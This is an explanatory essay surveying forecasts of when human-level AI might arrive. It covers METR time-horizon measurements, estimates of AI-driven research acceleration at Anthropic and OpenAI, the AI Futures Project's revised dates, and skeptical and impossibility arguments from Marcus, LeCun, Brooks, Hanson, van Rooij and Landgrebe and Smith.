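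The starting point is uncertain. METR warns that its earlier tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because the best models can already do most of those tasks. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon.

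But the forecast depends less on the starting figure than on the doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours instead of 16, the year-long horizon would come one doubling, or four to seven months, later. Even the full width of the interval for Opus 4.6 is only 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by 21 months.

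Requiring greater reliability also delays the date. In the spring of 2026, the best 80% horizon was about three hours, roughly a fifth of the best 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success on year-long tasks would therefore add about 2.4 doublings and move the two dates to the spring of 2029 and the late summer of 2031. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it would need many more tasks to measure them.

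A larger problem is that a machine with a year-long horizon could complete a year-long programming project half the time and still be unable to do many office jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Its human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the code might finish much sooner. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

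### How much AI speeds up AI research

If machines speed up the research that improves them, a forecast that extends the old rate of progress will predict too late a date. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its staff and internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

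The estimate draws on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also gives. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 suggests that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7.

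That number depends heavily on the comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster.

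Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. If the staff were 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, would have to be holding the company back.

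Skeptics can also point to Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, which reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, raised the estimate to 1.7, and METR's total of 1.9 is higher still because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's central estimate of 1.7 is compatible with the September finding because it is also below two, so the two assessments disagree less than the headlines suggest. But even a speedup of 1.5 times would be large enough to bring forecasts forward.

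METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", although company figures may exaggerate progress in other cases. It reached this conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data. METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D.

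Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A skeptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". METR's conclusion is still better evidence than a company's own announcement, because people outside the company saw the data and drew their own conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

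OpenAI publishes more detail about its agents' research, though no outsider has audited the figures. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete OpenAI's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff.

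Google's leaders have made similar claims with fewer numbers. *2027*, by the anonymous blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Sundar Pichai told investors on October 28 that AI was already speeding up how Google trains and releases models, and that he expected more acceleration over the following year.

### Judgment, and work outside the tests

Automating research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as writing code quickly. Companies have improved their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. METR's November tests included work of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models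 designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between tests and real work undermines the short timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. He also says that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

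OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check, using the same type of curve as METR's. If the two groups of tasks take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), the fitted curves give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for the March results and a little over two hours for the October results. The October figure is about an eighteenth of the working week that METR's tests suggest for Astra, so Naam is right that performance on tests greatly overstates performance on this work.

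The growth rate is less helpful to the skeptics. The 50% horizon rose from 50 minutes to a little over two hours in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would reach a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours in late 2030. But the October curve is flatter than the March one, and the 80% horizon it implies is only slightly longer, at about 16 minutes instead of 13. This is consistent with Naam's observation about reliability. None of these numbers is precise, because the calculation uses only two data points for each month and the 80% figures involve tasks far shorter than those in either group. But they suggest that agents' ability to sometimes complete harder research tasks is growing much faster than their reliability.

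People with short timelines reply that gaps like these have closed before. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, and the November reading of about a working week is near the top of her range. Success on OpenAI's longer research tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

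This is good evidence that agents will get better at research tasks with clear goals, since researchers measured the improvement on those tasks. It is weaker evidence that their judgment will improve, because METR has only just started testing judgment and has no trend to extrapolate. Hassabis still names learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, so his date of 2028 or 2029 depends on solving them within about three years.

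### How the AI Futures dates moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later, and has explained most of the changes. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

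Developments in 2025 gave forecasters reason to move their dates later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much larger training runs might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible. Lifland and Kokotajlo later compared the year with their scenario and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

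By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier again, to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give four reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They switched to METR's revised tasks, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months a doubling, that reduction alone makes the date about six months earlier. So a good part of the change came from his judgment about how much ability the job requires, not from a measurement.

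The group itself regarded the bar as a serious weakness of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift is now U, an automated coder needs an uplift of A, and the quantity U − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

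d × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These imply a wait of about 21 months from August 2026, until May 2028. But the current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR believed its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.2 and the other values unchanged, the date becomes May 2029, and with 1.04 it becomes the spring of 2030.

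After combining these methods with their own judgment, the three forecasters gave medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland also gave a one in ten chance to a date after October 2070. Although the three agreed about most of the evidence and had built a model together, their medians differed by more than two years and the late ends of their ranges differed by decades.

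In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, put his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher at about the end of 2028. In November all of the forecasters said it would probably arrive in 2027, and named METR's report on Anthropic as their biggest single reason. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated futures in which AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Also requiring that the factor was only 1.2 in May makes the date later, because that excludes many of the futures with the fastest growth.

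The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' reports and would all be wrong if those were misleading. The report also surprised the forecasters. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The model may have been badly wrong, but the new estimate could also be too high, which is quite possible given METR's wide range. The forecasters published their revision quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and had not settled on what the model got wrong.

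Others who take the same evidence seriously have changed their forecasts less. In the later post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

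## The case that they are decades or centuries away, or cannot be built

People who reject the near dates disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with the AI companies. Some think machines still lack a few important abilities, which will take one or more decades to develop. In 2017, Brooks and Hanson expected human-like machines to take a century or more. Others have published arguments that nobody can build such a machine by training it on data, or that nobody can build one at all. Evidence against one of these views doesn't necessarily count against the others. For example, a machine that did every office job in 2035 would be evidence against Brooks and Hanson's forecasts. But if it wasn't a language model, it wouldn't contradict someone who had only said that language models would never manage it.

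### Abilities that current systems lack

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, thinks that language models lack a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how one's own actions would change it. A system with a good world model can compare plans before acting. LeCun points to how quickly people learn. A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, because years of watching things move have already taught her what will happen if she turns the wheel too late. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He would rather train machines on video and other sensory data.

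It is hard to test whether a system has a world model, because it can answer questions about falling objects correctly without anyone knowing how it does so. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a group who think AGI has already arrived and say they can answer several objections, including that models lack a world model. They argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide. But those models were trained on far more text than any person has read, so the same performance may be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a person.

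Performance in unfamiliar surroundings would be more informative. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher with comparatively long timelines, told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both tasks require a system to anticipate the effects of its own actions, so success would greatly weaken LeCun's objection. For now the objection is more convincing about the physical world than about software, where agents already complete some tasks that take a person days.

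Gary Marcus thinks the main weakness of AI models is reasoning about situations unlike those in their training data. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he said he had first written about this problem in 1998. His examples included models that could not label the parts of an elephant or that drew five hands when asked for three. He also argued that scaling, or improving models by adding data and computing power, relies on an observed trend that had begun to fade. As evidence he cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which he found disappointing.

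The claim that progress was fading has held up poorly. The longest time horizon METR measured grew from hours to about a working week in the 13 months after GPT-5's release. Marcus could reply that scale alone didn't produce this growth, but anyone who treated GPT-5 as the start of a plateau would still have forecast too little progress.

His older claim about unfamiliar situations has more support. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point out that when a replacement built to limit such leaks first appeared, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on the old test. They acknowledge that the replacement was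 also harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap. The old test also had faults that could lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepts that the models are "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks and poor at some basic ones, but he considers AGI 70 to 80% complete and expects it within a couple of years. He and Marcus agree that the models are uneven but disagree about whether further work on the same kind of model will fix their worst failures. Marcus would combine specialized parts that work in different ways, as he thinks the mind does.

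Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought agents could not yet use computers well enough, handle enough kinds of input or keep learning on the job. He also cited his experience with self-driving cars, where a good demonstration came many years before a dependable product. He said each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

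Small error rates matter because errors accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. If each additional nine of reliability took two to three years, going from 90% to 99.99% would take six to nine years, which is close to Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

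Results on OpenAI's own research tasks partly support him, because the agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their ability to occasionally complete harder tasks. Models also still have trouble learning on the job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He thinks it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

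Someone who expects human-level AI soon can accept all of this. Kokotajlo told Patel that limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI systems do the research. If he is right, a missing ability will delay human-level AI for long only if it also keeps machines from automating AI research. An agent that can't fold laundry or learn a new job in a week might still design and run experiments well enough to help create a successor that can.

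### Limits on data, chips and physical work

Erdil doubts that automated research would remove the remaining obstacles so quickly. His median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They disagree mainly about the chance of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Each improved system would do better research, until, for example, ten years of progress took six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10 to 20% chance of this within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

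A simple model shows why forecasts can differ so much. Suppose that each doubling of the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles the software's efficiency *r* times, and that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the rate of research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, ten doublings take about 20 months. If *r* is 0.5 instead, ten doublings take more than 500 years, because each takes twice as long as the one before.

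Shortages of chips and data make the second outcome more likely. Testing an idea in AI research often means training a model, so a million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. They also couldn't obtain new measurements of the physical world just by thinking faster. Such a limit may explain why progress at Anthropic has sped up far less than its employees say their own work has. But nobody has yet measured what happens when machines do nearly all the research.

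Full automation also includes physical jobs, which require robots as well as software. Companies would have to design the robots, collect data on how to handle objects, and build enough machines to replace workers in kitchens, hospitals and building sites. Factories could speed this up, especially if robots helped to build them, but the factories would also take time to build. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but thinks that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

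Erdil now forecasts much earlier dates than he once did. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed AGI as three decades away. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year at 2055 to 2060. Growth above 5% is a different target from full automation, so the dates don't show exactly how far his forecasts have moved. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion in which Cotra's timelines were roughly three times as long as Kokotajlo's, and his own were three times as long as Cotra's.

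Calling Erdil a skeptic can also hide how much he agrees with people who have short timelines. He gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will exist before 2029.

### Bodies, and a trip to the Moon

Brooks has spent his career building robots, and his doubts come largely from what is difficult for robots. Around 1990 he argued that AI researchers had misjudged which parts of intelligence were hard. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see, move and survive in a changing world, then relatively little time to add language and abstract reasoning. Brooks inferred that perception and movement are the hard part and that reasoning should be fairly simple once they are in place. More recently he has emphasized touch. A human hand has thousands of touch sensors, and a robot trained on videos of hands gets none of the information from those sensors.

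Developments since then support only part of this argument. Handling objects has remained difficult for machines, as he expected. But language models learned to write, program and solve hard mathematical problems without bodies, which suggests that machines don't have to acquire abilities in the order that animals did. The argument from evolution therefore supports a long wait for capable robots more than it supports a long wait for machines that do office work.

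Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, gives a more general reason for doubt. He compares the AI research that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Airplanes changed war, trade and travel, and he expects current AI to have similarly large effects. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to airplanes would have taken anyone there, because the trip required rockets, which work on different principles. He admits that he believed this about AI before he thought of the analogy.

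He adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is. For planets of the same density, the speed needed to reach orbit is proportional to the diameter, and the fuel required rises exponentially with that speed. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometers per second and a required speed of 9.4, a rocket leaving Earth must weigh about ten times as much with fuel as without. On a planet twice as wide, the ratio would be about 110, and on one four times as wide, about 12,000. If intelligence is like this, a modest error about its difficulty could make the difference between a hard project and a hopeless one. Because the error could go either way, not knowing the difficulty is a reason to widen the forecast in both directions.

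The analogy with flight also implies a shorter wait than the "well over 100 years" Brooks estimated in 2017. Engineers needed a new technology to reach the Moon, but they landed people there in 1969, only 66 years after the first powered flight in 1903. Brooks dates AI's equivalent of powered flight to about 2010, and 66 years after that is 2076. A reader commented under his post that the analogy also ignores intermediate steps. Space between Earth and the Moon is mostly empty, but there may be many useful partial minds between current AI and human-level AI, and each could teach researchers something about how to build the next.

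### Hanson's two to four centuries

Robin Hanson based his longer forecast on researchers' judgments about their own subfields, such as computer vision or language processing. He asked them what share of the distance to human ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 years at 10% or 400 years at 5%. Most of the researchers reported no noticeable acceleration.

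This method has an advantage over asking researchers when machines will match people, because they describe past progress in an area they know well instead of guessing about the whole field or the distant future. But they still have to estimate how far away human ability is, and if they misjudge that distance, they will also misjudge the share already covered.

The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. If a subfield covers a share *x* of the distance in its first 20 years, and its pace doubles every *d* years, it covers the whole distance in

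d × log₂(1 + (2^(20/d) − 1)/x) years.

| Pace of progress | Total time if the first 20 years covered 10% | Total time if they covered 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200 years | 400 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 69 years | 88 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 50 years | 59 years |
| Doubles every 5 years | 36 years | 41 years |

Even a slow acceleration removes most of the wait, and the first two rows of the table differ by more than a century. If the pace doubles every 20 years, progress in the second decade of the period is only about 41% faster than in the first, a difference that researchers looking back could easily miss. So the fact that they had not noticed any acceleration is weak evidence that the pace was constant.

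Assuming a constant pace was reasonable in 2017, but it fits recent developments poorly. One could argue that computing power was already growing exponentially during those 20 years, so if that growth had produced only steady progress, more of it would produce more steady progress, and a slowdown in hardware would make the wait even longer. But at a constant pace, a subfield that had covered 5 to 10% of the distance by 2017 would have covered only about 7 to 15% by 2026, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading, writing and mathematics in 2025.

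Other abilities, such as storing new long-term memories, could still take much longer. Computers could not displace people in most jobs until they had every ability those jobs need, including the slowest to develop. Hanson's estimate may still be right for some subfield, but researchers would need to identify that subfield and show that it has been advancing at a steady pace.

### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

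The most formal argument that present methods cannot work at all is a proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim that finding a thinking machine by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the machine must handle that no realistic amount of time or data would be enough. For example, if every extra bit of complexity doubles the work, 20 extra bits multiply it by about a million. They don't claim that a thinking machine is impossible in principle, because they accept that human thinking may be a form of computation.

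The researchers imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has perfect data consisting of pairs of situations and human behaviors, drawn from a distribution *D*. Each situation *s* is a string of up to *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors a person might show in situation *s*. She must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

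Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the chance that a random behavior would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 4 of 16 possible behaviors would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. Her method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

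The proof shows that a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives samples of bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does meaningfully better than tossing a coin, and the solver must determine which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on new ones, and repeat this several times. A program that clearly beat chance would show that the perfect predictor exists, and repeated failure would show that it doesn't. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

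Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it carefully. They extend this conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind part by part, because a fast way to build the parts and combine them would be a fast way to build the whole.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. In Ingenia's task, *D*, the distribution to be learned, is the distribution of human behavior, but the step connecting the task to Perfect-vs-Chance lets *D* be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behavior but failed on some arbitrary code would complete Ingenia's task and still be useless for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore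 shows only that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. It does not show that human behavior is one of the distributions that methods fail to learn.

Human behavior has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. People's chess moves follow the rules, for instance, and photographs contain edges and objects instead of random dots. Guerzhoy points out that if the proof were sound, the same reasoning would show that no program could learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

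Someone might repair the proof by finding some part of human behavior that is as hard to learn as arbitrary code. People can follow complicated procedures, such as those for encrypting messages, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. But Guerzhoy doubts this would be a natural or interesting test of human-like intelligence, because another person without the key would fail it too. He also thinks a repaired proof would have to define human-like behavior precisely and account for learning methods especially suited to that behavior.

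Existing systems are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that actual AI fails even Ingenia's low standard. There are more possible strings of a hundred letters than atoms in the observable universe, and almost all of them are gibberish. Random text would almost never be a human-like reply, so a chatbot that gave a sensible one only 1% of the time would beat chance by an enormous factor. The researchers can fairly reply that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, so success in short conversations doesn't contradict it. But that doesn't address the gap Guerzhoy found. His objection leaves open whether human-like AI is achievable, and he doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

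### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, make the stronger claim that no method that runs on a computer can produce AGI. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argue that a machine would have to emulate human dialogue to be AGI. They say no program can do this because nobody can model mathematically how people behave in dialogue.

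Landgrebe and Smith base the first step of their argument on a distinction between what they call logic systems and complex systems. Explicit equations can capture the behavior of logic systems. Complex systems keep evolving, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond differently in different contexts and have no stable set of possible states. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare any computer version of a mind to a weather forecast, which only ever partly reproduces the weather.

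The mathematical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, in the sense that matters here, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as observing many cases at once:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to illustrate how this can fail. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds the expected amount is more than 130 times the starting money, but the typical player has about 0.5% of it left, so a prediction based only on the average would be badly wrong for almost everyone.

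Learning from data has a related weakness. A model that makes few errors on its training data will reliably make few errors on later data only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings constantly produce situations outside any distribution available for training, so no sample of human behavior is adequate. They don't accept that larger neural networks solve this. A theorem shows that a big enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, but not that training will find the right network or that human behavior is a fixed function.

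Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, but they reject the common objection that the brain is a physical system and so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They reply that it is a conjecture that a computer can simulate every physical process. They also argue that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, which they think nobody could ever obtain.

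Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this shows only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and does not exclude other kinds of theory. Rapaport adds that a machine may not need a perfect model of the human brain, and that perfection may even be unhelpful. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* objects that Landgrebe and Smith use the idea of sufficiently faithful emulation in two senses, reproducing one particular brain and reproducing the kind of thing that brains do. It argues that one of their premises is false in either sense.

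Their own comparison with the weather shows why the difference matters. No computer can predict the exact weather in Paris a year from today, but a program can generate a year of plausible Paris weather. Similarly, a machine can hold a good conversation without predicting what a particular person will say next, as long as it responds as well as some person might.

Landgrebe and Smith also accept that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and define intelligence as this ability. Brains do this without a complete mathematical model of the world or of themselves. A physical system can therefore cope with unpredictable surroundings without such a model, so Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why an artificial one could not. They would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only follow a model its builders have constructed. But modern systems learn behavior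 that nobody specified, and the dispute is over whether this learning can extend far enough.

Landgrebe and Smith chose dialogue as their example in 2019, and it now looks less favorable to them. According to Daily Nous, the writers who think AGI has arrived claim that some current systems converse at the level of a Turing test and match human experts at other tasks. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, Landgrebe and Smith respond that such systems do not understand the text they receive or produce. They may be right, but they originally argued that machines could not reproduce the behavior, which is a different claim from saying that machines lack understanding.

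In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that tests built from new material, continually replaced and protected from leaks, would show that machines can't cope with text unlike anything in their training. Current models still do worse on such tests, but they score well above zero. OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly on the company's own research tasks, whose solutions are unlikely to be on the public internet. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. Good scores on better tests would not prove it possible either, but steady improvement would make their explanation of earlier successes much less plausible.

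### Dates and doubts

Only Hanson calculates a date from stated inputs, and that date comes more than a century sooner if progress accelerates even slowly. Erdil's estimate of 2040 is a judgment about how much the need for chips, data and physical work will slow automation. It should move earlier if AI research speeds up sharply without more chips, and later if adding automated researchers stops helping.

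Karpathy's decade and the 20 to 50 years Marcus gave in 2017 are estimates of how long it will take to invent the abilities that AI lacks. The weaknesses they list don't determine those numbers, because a missing ability could take one year or 50 to invent. Marcus told IEEE Spectrum that once more powerful techniques arrived, "the sky will be the limit". LeCun also objects to the current method, but someone could agree with him and still expect a better one soon. Brooks predicts at least a century, but his flight analogy doesn't justify that number, and he says we cannot yet estimate how hard the problem is.

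The two impossibility arguments would rule out any date if they succeeded. Published replies show serious gaps in both, but the arguments are still a reason to doubt that training on past data will be enough. That doubt should move some probability toward later dates. How much depends on how long researchers would need to find another method and how much AI systems could help them find it.

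## Whether builders must first understand the brain

Many people who expect a long wait start from the brain instead of from the machines. Neuroscientists can't yet explain how electrical pulses become thoughts, and it seems odd that engineers could build something nobody can explain. The details vary, but most arguments of this kind have four premises:

1. Human thinking depends on some faculty, such as memory or emotion.
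2. Scientists do not know how the brain produces that faculty.
3. Nobody can build a machine with that faculty until scientists do know.
4. Scientists are a long way from knowing.

The fourth premise is a forecast about neuroscience, and it becomes a forecast about machines only if the third is true. A neuroscientist might be certain that nobody will explain some essential faculty before 2150, but that delays human-like machines until after 2150 only if builders need the explanation. Someone who shares that certainty and sees a 30% chance that builders need the explanation should put at least 30% of their probability after 2150, and base the rest of the forecast on evidence about AI.

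### The complexity brake and the neural code

The best-known version of the argument came from Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Kurzweil had forecast a "singularity" by 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed our own. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) replied that faster computers would not be enough, because nobody could write the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

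They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialized knowledge to describe it, and their theories grow more complicated. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain's circuits, each of which evolution and experience have shaped separately. Honan reports in Big Think that Allen compared the task to that of a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

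In *The Singularity and the Neural Code* (Scientific American, 2016), the journalist John Horgan pointed to a more specific gap. Scientists have not deciphered the neural code, the set of rules by which the brain turns electrical pulses, or spikes, into perceptions, memories and intentions. In the 1930s Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons fire faster when a stimulus is stronger, which suggests that the firing rate carries the message. If 1 marks a spike, then 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing under a rate code because each contains three spikes, but they could mean different things under a temporal code because the spikes come at different moments. Other researchers look for the message in the joint activity of many neurons. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Horgan that scientists know too little to rule out any scheme, and that there may be no universal code.

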